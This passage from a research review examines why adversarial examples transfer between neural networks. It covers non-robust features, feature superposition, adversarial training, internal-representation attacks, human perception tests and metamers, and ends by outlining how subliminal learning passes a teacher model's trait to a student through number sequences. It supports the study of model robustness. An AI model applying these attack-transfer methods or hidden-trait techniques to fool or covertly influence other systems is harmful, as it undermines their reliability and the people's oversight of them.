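These networks misclassified less than 1 per cent of the unaltered images. Adversarial examples made for one network fooled another only 2 to 20 per cent of the time, but random noise of size 0.1, larger than any of the attacks on these three networks, caused almost no errors. Szegedy and colleagues also split the training images into two halves of 30,000 and found that adversarial examples transferred between networks trained on different halves. Memorising the same images therefore can't explain the networks' shared weakness, though both halves came from the same collection.

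Attacks on the linear classifier with heavily penalised weights transferred best, even though it had a high error rate of about 20 per cent. One reason is that these attacks were larger. Another may be that a very strong penalty leaves the weights roughly proportional to the differences between the average images of the digits. An attack then adds a faint picture of another digit, and any network that recognises digits might respond to that.

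### Do the classifiers have similar weights?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks respond almost linearly to small changes to their input, and that this explains both adversarial examples and their transfer. As Klause and Bunzel (2025) describe the argument in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, adversarial examples transfer because the change to the image lines up closely with the models' weights.

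A large enough attack can fool two models even if their weights are not closely aligned. Suppose two linear classifiers have weights of equal size, and a share p of the weights have the same sign in both. An attack on the first moves the second's score 2p − 1 times as far as the first's, because changes to pixels whose weights match in sign move both scores the same way, and the other changes move them in opposite ways. If 55 per cent of the signs match, the second score moves a tenth as far. An attack ten times larger than needed to fool the first classifier would fool both, assuming that both were equally confident to begin with. Random noise of the same size would do almost nothing. The need for a larger attack is one reason transfer rates fall sharply when researchers limit the size of the change.

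The evidence for the linear account is mixed. According to Klause and Bunzel, Liu and colleagues (2017) found that it did not hold for models trained on ImageNet. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, point out that some adversarial examples violate the classifier's local linearity, and that less linear classifiers are not more robust. Near-linearity explains how tiny changes can add up to a large effect, but not why separately trained networks would have aligned weights.

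### Overlapping sets of directions

An attacker can usually choose from many directions. Suppose the shortest change that fools a linear classifier has length d. A longer change, of length ε, also fools it if ε cos θ is at least d, where θ is the angle between the two changes. We can choose k mutually perpendicular directions that each have a cosine of 1/√k with the shortest change. A change of length ε in any of these directions fools the classifier if k is at most (ε/d)². An attacker who can make a change five times the minimum length therefore has 25 perpendicular directions that work.

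Tramèr and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured such sets of directions, which they called adversarial subspaces. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Tramèr's team found that the subspaces of different models overlap significantly, and identified this overlap as a source of transfer. The finding helps explain transfer, because two models need to share only some of their weak directions, not the single weakest one. But it doesn't explain why the subspaces overlap.

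Two models' adversarial examples need not overlap, even if both models are perfectly accurate. Tramèr and colleagues also gave examples where attacks do not transfer, and others are easy to construct. Suppose every image has two pixels, and both equal 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. One classifier uses only the left pixel and another uses only the right. They give the same answer for every ordinary image, but an attack on the first changes only the left pixel and has no effect on the second. If both classifiers used the sum of the two pixels, every attack would transfer. Whether attacks transfer therefore depends on which of the available features the models use.

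### Faint patterns in the data

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that models share weaknesses because they learn the same useful but fragile patterns from their data. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image x. With labels y of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if this average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful, but the attacker can reverse its relation to the label.

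Suppose dogs and cats differ by a faint pattern across 10,000 pixels. In dogs, the pattern shifts each pixel by 0.01, some up and some down, and in cats each shift is reversed. Each pixel also varies randomly from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.3, so nobody could see the pattern. But averaging over all the pixels reduces the random variation to 0.003, and a classifier that does this will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker can turn a dog's pattern into a cat's by moving each pixel by 0.02. The change will fool any classifier that relies on the pattern, whichever images it learned from.

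To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set with labels that look wrong:

1. Take a training image, such as a picture of a dog, and choose another label, such as "cat".
2. Change the image slightly until an ordinary classifier labels it "cat".
3. Put the altered image, which still looks like a dog, in a new training set with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
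5. Test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new network learned enough from the adversarial changes to classify many ordinary images correctly, so those changes could not have exploited only quirks of the first classifier. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes and Restricted ImageNet contains photographs in nine broad classes, so guessing would be correct about 10 per cent of the time on the first and 11 per cent on the second.

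| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class given one fixed new label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing, although its numbers are lower. When the new labels are random, the attack may slightly alter visible features in the direction of the new label, and a network could learn from that. In the last row, every dog becomes a "cat", so visible features predict the wrong answer for ordinary images, and a network that relied on them would do worse than guessing. The 43.7 per cent accuracy must therefore come from the faint patterns.

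Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether these patterns were linked to transfer. They trained networks of five designs on a relabelled set made by attacking a ResNet-50, and measured how often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of the same designs. Designs that reached higher accuracy after training on the relabelled set were also more vulnerable to the transferred attacks, as we would expect if transfer depends on learning similar faint patterns. However, a correlation across five designs is limited evidence, since some designs might resemble ResNet-50 in other ways that raise both accuracy and vulnerability.

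The faint patterns could be accidents of a dataset or parts of the objects, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, found evidence that at least some belong to the objects. They trained networks on relabelled images, with each class given a fixed new label, then tested them on images built to contain only the features used by an adversarially trained classifier, which relies less on faint patterns. With nine classes, the networks were right 22 to 24 per cent of the time, about twice as often as guessing would be. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, they were right 11 to 14 per cent of the time, which is weak evidence because guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

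Adversarial examples can transfer between two models whether both have learned something true of dogs, such as the texture of their noses, or only a quirk of how someone collected the photographs. Transfer alone therefore doesn't show that the models have converged on something true of dogs, because they may only have learned from the same source.

### Some adversarial examples are just bugs

Nakkiran (2019) replied to Ilyas and colleagues in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. By their account, Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples designed not to transfer, and found that a network could not learn to classify ordinary images from them. These examples fool a classifier without using any pattern that is useful for the task.

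This result shows that faint but useful patterns are not the only cause of adversarial examples, as Ilyas and colleagues accept. It also fits their explanation of transfer, because the changes that failed to transfer were the ones that contained nothing useful to learn. In the example of the 10,000 pixels, a network might have a large weight on a pattern unrelated to dogs and cats. An attacker could exploit that weight, but another network would be unlikely to share it.

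A classifier can be vulnerable to attack because of patterns that other models also learn or because of bugs of its own, so its vulnerability alone doesn't show what it has in common with other models. Attackers don't need to separate the two. PGD changes the input in whatever direction raises the source model's loss fastest, so a typical attack may exploit both. A low transfer rate could mean that two models share few patterns, or that most of the attack's limited change to the input exploited bugs in the source model.

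### Interference between features

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, look for the cause in how a network represents features. A layer with a few hundred dimensions can represent thousands of features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The features then interfere with each other, because activating one also slightly activates others whose directions are not perpendicular to it.

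Suppose a network receives evidence for cat, dog and car, but has only two dimensions to store it in. It represents cat as (1, 0), dog as (0, 1) and car as (0.6, −0.8). It multiplies each vector by the evidence for its class, adds the results, and scores each class by the inner product of this sum with the class's vector. A second network is the same except that it represents car as (−0.6, 0.8). Both networks classify an image with evidence of 0.4 for cat, 0.7 for dog and 0 for car as a dog. An attacker then changes the evidence to 0.48 for cat, 0.62 for dog and 0.11 for car. Most of the evidence is still for dog.

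| | Cat score | Dog score | Car score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network, original image | 0.40 | 0.70 | −0.32 | dog |
| First network, altered image | 0.55 | 0.53 | −0.10 | cat |
| Second network, original image | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.32 | dog |
| Second network, altered image | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.32 | dog |

The attack on the first network works because the direction for car points partly towards cat and away from dog. In the second network, car has the opposite effect and cancels the rest of the attack. But if we rotated all the first network's vectors together, their inner products and all three scores would stay the same, so the attack would work just as well. Stevinson and colleagues prove more generally that networks of this type have the same best attacks if their feature vectors differ only by a rotation, which guarantees that these attacks transfer between them.

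The researchers tested this idea by training small networks of this kind from different random starting points and varying how often evidence for different classes occurred together in the training data. Networks tend to arrange features to reduce interference between those that often occur together, so stronger correlations leave fewer good arrangements.

| Training data | Arrangement of features across networks | Transfer rate |
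|---|---|---|
| Classes arranged in a circle, with neighbours often occurring together | Nearly identical | 98% |
| Classes correlated in pairs | Partly fixed | 33% |
| No correlations | Highly variable | 5% |

The networks had the same design and task in all three cases, so similar training alone was not enough for attacks to transfer. Attacks transferred when the structure of the data led separate networks to arrange their features in the same way. This is a small example of convergence, though these networks had all learned from the same distribution of data. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, they kept the features perpendicular, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples.

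The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the final scores. They used the overlap between the classes' vectors to predict how an attack aimed at one class would change the scores of the others. When the layer had only two dimensions for the ten classes, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.89, but the classifier was only 59 per cent accurate. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89 per cent and the correlation fell to 0.16. Overlap patterns were similar across networks trained from different starting points, as the explanation requires, but these experiments tested only the structure of the attacks, not whether they transferred. Stevinson and colleagues claim that interference is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

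The interference and faint-pattern explanations are compatible. A faint pattern in the pixels may be useful evidence, or it may only activate a feature that happens to overlap with the wrong class. Either way, an attack transfers if the second network responds to the pattern the same way.

### Robust training changes what models share

If attacks transfer because models use the same fragile patterns, training models to ignore those patterns should change what transfers. Adversarial training does this by attacking the network throughout training and teaching it the correct labels for the altered images. Formally, it chooses weights to minimise the average over the training images of

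max J(x + δ, y), over all changes δ within the allowed limit

Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced a network's error on digits altered to fool it from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Examples made to fool the adversarially trained network also fooled an ordinary one 40.9 per cent of the time, while examples made to fool the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6 per cent of the time.

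Springer and colleagues tested whether robust classifiers' features are more widely shared. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they altered an unrelated image until a source classifier represented the two in almost the same way. They then showed the altered image to an ordinary classifier trained separately. It assigned the test image's class to 58 per cent of the images made with another ordinary classifier, and to 80 per cent of those made with a slightly robust one. With the most robust source, the figure was only 56 per cent, perhaps because strong adversarial training also removes some useful features. Adversarial attacks showed a similar pattern. Examples made with a slightly robust source were only slightly more likely to cause an error in another classifier, but much more likely to cause the specific error the attacker chose.

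Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, generated adversarial examples by attacking four ordinary and four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. They then measured the accuracy of eight larger networks of each type on those examples. Lower accuracy means stronger transfer.

| Source of the attack | Accuracy of ordinary targets | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets |
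|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained networks | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The adversarially trained networks made more errors even without an attack, with accuracies of only 50 to 72 per cent across the designs in the study. The fairest comparison is therefore between sources within a column. Replacing ordinary sources with adversarially trained ones lowered accuracy by 6 points for ordinary targets and by 35 points for adversarially trained targets. This suggests that adversarially trained networks have weaknesses in common that ordinary networks share much less.

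However, Awad and colleagues let each colour value change by up to 16 out of 255, and Wang and colleagues warn that changes this large may spoil parts of the image that any classifier needs. With the same limit, they found that images made by a simple PGD attack on one robust classifier fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 6.2 per cent for images made by the same attack on an ordinary ResNet-50.

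They therefore repeated the test on robust classifiers with a limit of 4. PGD attacks transferred between four robust classifiers of different designs only 5.8 per cent of the time, partly because robust classifiers are hard to fool at all. Direct attacks on each one succeeded 14 to 42 per cent of the time. Transferred attacks were 10 to 32 per cent as successful as direct attacks on the same target, and 18 per cent on average. The classifiers' weaknesses overlap noticeably but are far from the same.

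Wang and colleagues also compared the models' sensitivities without relying on successful attacks. For each colour value in an image, they recorded whether increasing it would noticeably raise the loss, noticeably lower it, or do neither. The resulting maps were almost unrelated between ordinary classifiers, and between ordinary and robust ones, but were consistently similar between robust classifiers, even those with different designs. Attacks could fail to transfer even between models with the same design. PGD attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 only 0.4 per cent of the time, and attacks in the other direction succeeded 5.6 per cent of the time.

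These nearly unrelated maps could be compatible with Springer and colleagues' result that ordinary classifiers share many features, because the two studies tested different things. Springer and colleagues used two networks of the same design and only ten classes, and altered the images as much as needed to match a whole representation. Wang and colleagues compared different designs on ImageNet and measured only the effect of tiny changes to single pixels. Two classifiers could respond to the same broad patterns while their sensitivities to individual pixels look unrelated. The earlier calculation shows how this could happen, since a 10 per cent overlap in direction would hardly show in such a map but could still let a large attack transfer.

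The features that robust classifiers share also appear to differ from those that ordinary classifiers share. Awad and colleagues examined which parts of an ostrich photograph influenced two versions of the same network. The adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on the texture of the feathers and parts of the background. This is only one example, but it fits the idea that adversarial training leaves a network relying on fewer features, which are easier for people to see. When two such networks share a weakness, it may be because both rely on visible features such as an ostrich's shape, which is less surprising than if both relied on a pattern that no person can see.

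### What transfer adds to a similarity score

CKA and neighbour overlap compare models on ordinary images, where different clues usually appear together. A photo of a dog contains both a dog's shape and the faint patterns that go with dogs. If one classifier uses the shape and another uses a faint pattern, they may still arrange the images in the same way. An adversarial example separates the clues by keeping the dog's shape and adding the faint pattern of a cat. If two classifiers both label this image a cat, they both respond to the pattern.

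If each of the two-pixel classifiers represents an image by the pixel it uses, their representations are identical for every ordinary image and their CKA is 1, the maximum, yet no attack on one affects the other. Calibrating the CKA score or adding more ordinary images would not reveal this difference, because the two pixels always match in ordinary images.

Transfer is also a narrower test than a similarity score. It tests only the models' outputs near particular images, and two models can respond alike to a change in an image without sharing the geometry of their internal representations. Transfer also depends on the attack, as the difference between PGD and OPS shows.

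Klause and Bunzel tested whether CKA predicts transfer between 20 convolutional networks. Across all the networks, CKA did not correlate consistently with transfer for any attack, and a score that used only layers at similar depths did no better. A decision tree predicted the success of some attacks accurately. But those attacks succeeded at almost the same rate for every pair of networks, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so always guessing the average would also have been accurate. The tree also used the number of layers in each network, which could have helped it recognise the few networks that were harder to fool.

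This study was not a very sensitive test. The CKA scores lay between 0.32 and 0.57, and the success rates for 11 of the 14 attacks had a standard deviation of 7 points or less, which left little variation to correlate. Oddly, PGD attacks that aimed for a chosen error succeeded more often on average (75 per cent) than those that counted any error (46 per cent), although a chosen error should be harder to transfer. In Stevinson and colleagues' small networks, by contrast, similarity and transfer rose together. They compared the directions of the features that the attacks exploited, whereas Klause and Bunzel averaged over whole networks.

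## Does fooling two models with one input require shared internal geometry?

One altered image can fool two networks that represent their inputs quite differently, because whether the image fools both depends only on what the networks output. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple kind of network. It also proves that an attack on one network's internal representations generally fails when applied to another's, even when the two networks compute exactly the same function.

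### The same function from different representations

Suppose a network turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and outputs the inner product w·φ(x), where w is a fixed vector. A second network has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the output vector Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. As with the two-layer network in the first section, the change of basis cancels in the output, so the two networks compute the same function. If an attacker changes the input to x + δ, both outputs become w·φ(x + δ), so every attack on the input transfers perfectly, whatever Q is.

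Suppose the attacker leaves the input alone and adds a vector d to the representation, as in steering. The first network's output changes by w·d, and the second's changes by (Qᵀw)·d, which equals w·(Qd). The two changes are the same only if w·(Qd) = w·d, which an arbitrary Q won't satisfy.

The table shows three networks that compute the same function. The attacker adds the vector (1, 2) to each network's representation.

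| | Representation of x | Output vector | Output | Change caused by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | 5 | +5 |
| Representation given a quarter turn | (−1, 3) | (−2, 1) | 5 | 0 |
| First coordinate doubled, second halved | (6, 0.5) | (0.5, 4) | 5 | +8.5 |

The quarter-turned network has the same geometry as the first, but the attack has no effect on it. The stretched network has a different geometry, and the attack affects it more than it affects the first network. Without a map between the networks, whether an internal attack succeeds depends on their coordinates, so its success is a poor guide to their geometry.

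### How much of an internal attack survives a random rotation

Among internal attacks of a given length, the one that raises the first network's output most points along w. If Q is a random rotation, the attack's effect on the second network, as a fraction of its effect on the first, is

R = w·(Qw) / |w|² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. The rotated vector is equally likely to point in any direction. If we scale it to length 1, the squares of its H coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square is 1/H on average. R is the coordinate along w, so it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√H. In many dimensions it closely follows a bell curve, and its average size, ignoring the sign, is about √(2/(πH)).

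For a representation of 768 numbers, this is √(2/(π × 768)), or about 0.03. The attack then typically keeps about 3 per cent of its effect, and half the time it pushes the output the wrong way.

By Gupta and colleagues' own formula, the size of the effect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions, so four times as many dimensions halve it. They describe this decline as exponential, but only the probability of strong transfer falls exponentially. By their bound, the chance of keeping at least a fifth of the effect, in either direction, is below one in two million at 768 dimensions.

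### What input attacks and internal attacks can show

Adversarial transfer does not require shared geometry, because Q can be any invertible matrix. Transfer is evidence that the two models' outputs agree, specifically on the altered inputs.

Shared geometry can still be the reason that two networks agree. In the small networks of Stevinson and colleagues, attacks transferred far more often when the networks arranged their features alike. Those networks multiply the input by a matrix E and score class c by the inner product of the result with a vector w_c. Stevinson and colleagues prove that the best attack of a given length for raising class k over class j is proportional to

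Eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

Replacing E with AE and every w_c with A⁻ᵀw_c leaves the best attack unchanged, because the A's cancel. This holds for any invertible A, not only for rotations. Geometry mattered in the experiments because training made each w_c point roughly in the direction that encoded the network's evidence for class c, so networks with different arrangements of these directions also computed different functions.

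Larger trained networks don't always show such a close link. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) compared ImageNet classifiers separately on images where their predictions agreed and on images where they disagreed. The representations were more similar on the images where predictions disagreed, according to measures that use the whole set of images. Only the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours was slightly lower on those images.

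The proof also implies that when an internal attack is copied into another network without a map, its failure is no evidence against shared geometry. Such an attack will almost certainly fail even in a rotated copy of the original network, which has exactly the same geometry. This is why researchers fit a map before they move a steering vector from one model to another.

### Ten image classifiers

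Gupta and colleagues tested the contrast on ten ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. Each reached about 95 per cent accuracy. They took 20 images of one class and searched for a single change that would make a network assign them to another chosen class. They added the change either to the images or to the activations at one of four layers. They optimised each attack on one, three, five or seven of the networks and then tried it on others.

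Attacks on the images fooled new networks about as often as they fooled the networks they were made for, or slightly less often. Internal attacks succeeded in the networks they were made for but hardly ever in new ones. Making the internal attacks larger or optimising them on more networks didn't help. Internal attacks at the first layer occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much there.

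The proof predicts this result, but the result doesn't show whether the ten networks share their geometry. Two ResNet-18s that differed only in the order of their neurons would probably give the same result, because a change meant for one neuron would be applied to another that responds to something else. A test for shared geometry would have to fit a map between the networks on ordinary images and use it to transfer the attack. The changes to the images were also large. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit in the experiment, 0.25, was about four times the limit of 16 out of 255 in the previous section. The high transfer rates may not hold for changes that are hard to see.

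In language models and vision-language models, Gupta and colleagues likewise found that attacks on the input could transfer, while internal attacks transferred only between models whose representations were already closely aligned. They measured alignment partly by the cosine between the two models' raw vectors for the same input. A rotated copy of a model's representations has the same geometry but could score close to zero on this measure, so alignment in this sense is stricter than shared geometry.

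### Do adversarial images influence people?

Testing adversarial transfer requires only inputs and outputs, so researchers can test it on people, whose internal representations they cannot attack directly. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs to fool ten convolutional networks at once. They first added a layer to the networks that blurs images the way the eye does away from the centre of gaze. Each colour value could change by up to 32 out of 255, which is visible but doesn't normally change what people think the picture shows. Then 38 people saw the images for about 63 milliseconds each and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

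People made more errors on the altered images than on the originals. The changes might simply have made the pictures harder to see, so Elsayed and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they flipped the same change upside down before adding it to the image. People made fewer errors than with the unflipped change, although the difference was only borderline for spiders and snakes. In the second, they altered a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, towards "cat" or "dog" and still made people choose between those two answers. For all three pairs of classes, people chose the class the picture had been altered towards more than half the time, which poor image quality can't explain.

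The images generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, therefore tested for a subtler influence. They let people view two altered versions of the same picture for as long as they liked, with changes of 2 to 16 out of 255. For example, they might alter one version of an omelette picture towards "cat" and the other towards a second class, then ask which looked more like a cat. In other trials they asked about the second class, so people could not get both questions right simply by preferring the clearer picture.

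When the attack changed pixel values by only 2 out of 255, people gave the answer it favoured 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A network not used to make the images gave that answer 85.3 per cent of the time. The human effect, measured in almost 400 participants, is statistically reliable but very small. People and networks respond to some of the same faint patterns, but the networks depend on them far more.

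Perturbations from convolutional networks and from transformers both influenced people, although the two designs process images quite differently. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks agree because both are sensitive to subtle statistics of natural images, not because the networks' design resembles the brain. This fits the explanation that adversarial examples transfer because of faint but useful patterns.

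Results with more obviously artificial images have been less consistent. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict the label a network would give an image, even one that looked like television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that this agreement was weak and depended on the choice of images and possible answers. People could make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When the experimenters controlled for these factors, agreement fell to near chance. Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments are less open to this objection, because both pictures in a pair came from the same original.

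Adversarially trained networks can influence people much more strongly. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to design image changes ten times as large as those in the networks' training. About 90 per cent of the time, people no longer reported the original category. Small changes designed with ordinary networks had very little effect on people. However, if nine out of ten people see something new in a picture, the attack has arguably changed what the picture shows, so the new answer is no longer a mistake.

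### Inputs that one network cannot tell apart

Adversarial transfer tests whether two systems react to the same changes, but we can also test whether they ignore the same changes. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, using model metamers, which are inputs that differ from a natural image or sound but produce almost the same activations at some stage of a network. They made each metamer by adjusting random noise until its activations matched those of the original, much like the substitute images in the stricter stitching test described earlier. They accepted a metamer only if the match was far closer than between two random natural inputs and the network gave it the same label as the original.

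Feather and colleagues then asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. People recognised metamers from the early stages, which closely resembled the original pictures. Their accuracy fell almost to chance for metamers from the late stages of standard networks, and many of these images looked like noise. Networks trained without labels and networks trained to recognise spoken words gave similar results.

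Other networks did little better than people, and generally failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across many networks and stages, the metamers that were hard for people to recognise were also hard for other networks. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some differences that people and other networks do not.

### Why metamers reveal what adversarial transfer misses

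Suppose network A scores an image by one feature, a, and network B scores it by a + 0.1b, where b is a second feature. A positive score means "dog" and a negative score means "cat". In ordinary pictures, both features are 1 for dogs and −1 for cats.

| Image | a | b | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 1 | 1 | 1 (dog) | 1.1 (dog) |
| Attack on A | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 (cat) | −0.1 (cat) |
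| Attack on B | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 (cat) | −0.22 (cat) |
| Metamer for A | 1 | −20 | 1 (dog) | −1 (cat) |

The attacks transfer in both directions because the networks share the feature that matters most, and a small change to b has little effect. A metamer for A can have any value of b, including values that never occur in ordinary pictures, so it reveals the difference between the networks.

Real networks have many more ways to differ. If a layer computed 2,048 numbers linearly from the 150,528 values of an image, it would ignore at least 148,480 independent directions. A metamer generated from noise has to match the original picture only in what the network responds to, and the rest can remain noise. A second network will recognise the metamer only if the first responds to enough of the information the second needs for recognition. An adversarial attack, however, can transfer when two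 networks share just a few sensitive directions.

Metamers also provide evidence about geometry that a failed internal attack does not. Suppose two images, x and x′, have the same representation in the first network. The distance between them there is zero, and rotating or stretching that network's space doesn't change it. If a second network gives the two images different labels, its representations of them must differ, so no map, however flexible, can turn the first network's vectors into the second's for both images. Two networks can therefore have the same geometry on natural images but different geometries on a wider set of inputs.

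Resistance to adversarial attacks does not guarantee recognisable metamers, since a network can ignore every change that people ignore and many others as well. Adversarial training made metamers easier for people and other networks to recognise. But among adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant relation between how robust a network was and how well people recognised its metamers. They also found that people recognised the metamers of one modified version of AlexNet much better than those of another that was about equally robust.

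### How far the result depends on the search

Many images may match a given set of activations. The search for metamers finds only some of them, and Feather and colleagues acknowledge that it may not sample them evenly. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search for images that a network treats alike. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these images far better than they recognised metamers, although the images lay further from the originals. So a network's late layers also ignore some changes that leave a picture recognisable, and metamers that start from noise may make networks seem less alike than they are.

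In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) matched each metamer to several networks in turn. Late-stage metamers matched to groups of convolutional networks stayed recognisable to networks outside the group, but those matched to ordinary transformers did not. Lukas and colleagues suggest that matching several networks removes the peculiarities of each and leaves the features they share. But there may be a simpler explanation, because a metamer matched to four networks has to preserve whatever any of them uses, and so keeps more of the original picture even if the four have little in common.

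In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured how much images can vary while one network confidently assigns them to the same class. They started from random noise and adjusted each image until a CIFAR-10 classifier was more than 90 per cent confident of the class. These images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 10 for real pictures of a class. Much of this variation probably comes from the starting noise. But the classifier became confident even though that noise remained, which helps explain why metamers can look like noise to people.

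### Pictures that robust networks classify differently

Classifiers rarely have to label noise, so disagreement about it may matter little in practice. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures containing object-like forms that two adversarially trained classifiers put in different classes, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes.

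Other people's choices predicted a person's answer about 86 per cent of the time, while each of the four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's answers 49 to 51 per cent of the time. The classifiers' agreement with people had to average 50 per cent, because the two behind each picture always gave opposite answers. One classifier could still have matched people much better than the others, but none did.

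Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust classifiers that had played no part in making the pictures, which gives a fairer comparison.

| Comparison | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 81.3% |
| A classifier and a person | 67.3% |
| Two classifiers | 67.2% |

On these pictures, the classifiers agreed with one another no more than they agreed with people. Agreement would be higher on ordinary photographs, since the search looked for pictures on which robust classifiers disagree. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a network's answers only close to its training images, and their search could move much further away.

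## Does transfer show convergence, or only shared data and ancestry?

A successful transfer shows that two models have something in common, but not how they got it. They might have arrived at it independently, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts. They might also have started from the same weights, learned from the same text or labels, or learned from each other's outputs.

### What each cause predicts

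| Possible cause | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Common starting weights | Vectors match even without a map, and transfer drops sharply between models that started from different weights |
| Distillation (training one model to imitate another) | Transfer follows the links between teachers and students, even across different designs |
| Overlapping training data | Transfer weakens as the overlap shrinks |
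| Shared human labels | Models agree on the distinctions in the labels, and agree less if they never learned from labels |
| Similar design | Models agree to some extent before any training |
| Convergence | Transfer survives when the models share none of the above, and improves as models become more capable |

Several of these causes can operate at once, and overlapping data is especially hard to separate from convergence. Suppose two language models learn from different documents, and both place "dog" near "puppy" because people often use the two words together. This could count as convergence, since people write that way because of what dogs are like, or it could just reflect a shared habit of human writing. Comparing language models with models that learned only from images helps to distinguish the two explanations.

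### Embedding models built on the same network

There is no reason to expect two networks that start from different random weights to use the same coordinates. If their vectors match without being mapped from one space to the other, the most likely explanation is common ancestry. Jha and colleagues compared unmapped vectors as a baseline for vec2vec. Of their text models, GTE, E5 and Stella build on BERT, GTR on T5 and Granite on RoBERTa.

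| Pairs of models | Cosine without translation | Top-1 accuracy without translation |
|---|---|---|
| Both built on BERT | 0.38 to 0.68 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Built on different networks | −0.03 to 0.04 | 0.00 |

The three BERT models' later training evidently left much of BERT's coordinate system in place. Their agreement is therefore no evidence of convergence.

Common starting weights can't explain why translation works between models built on different networks. Linear maps that Dar fitted without paired data reached a top-1 accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00 on such pairs. The centred cosine between a translated vector and its target averaged 0.55 for these pairs, compared with 0.65 for pairs built on BERT. Common ancestry brings the embeddings somewhat closer, but most of the agreement remains without it.

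Overlapping training data could still explain that agreement. Both studies fitted and tested their maps on Natural Questions, whose passages come from Wikipedia, a common source of training text. If the models agree mainly on text they have all seen, they should agree less on specialised text. When Jha and colleagues applied their translators to medical records, average accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.21 for models built on different networks, and from 1.00 to 0.69 for those built on BERT. But the translators had learned only from Wikipedia passages, so they may have failed on medical records even if the models still agreed there. Fitting a rotation on paired medical records and testing it on new ones would show whether the models themselves agree less on such text.

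Distillation could also explain the transfer. The paper on Stella that Dar cites has "distillation" in its title, so Stella may have learned from other embedding models. A student model trained to reproduce a teacher's similarities between texts acquires the teacher's geometry, whatever network the student is built on. We would need to know whether two embedding models shared a teacher before counting them as independent.

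### Traits that pass through number sequences

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered an effect that seemed to depend entirely on ancestry. In subliminal learning, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises their finding, a student model picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated data, as long as both share a base model. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Tell a language model that it loves cats. This is the teacher.
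2. Ask the teacher to continue sequences of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. Train a fresh copy of the original model on these numbers. This is the student.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before, although it has seen only numbers. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains why common starting weights can produce this effect. Suppose a teacher's weights differ from the original model's by a small vector t, and training on the teacher's data changes the student's weights by u. The squared distance between student and teacher then changes by

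|u|² − 2u·t

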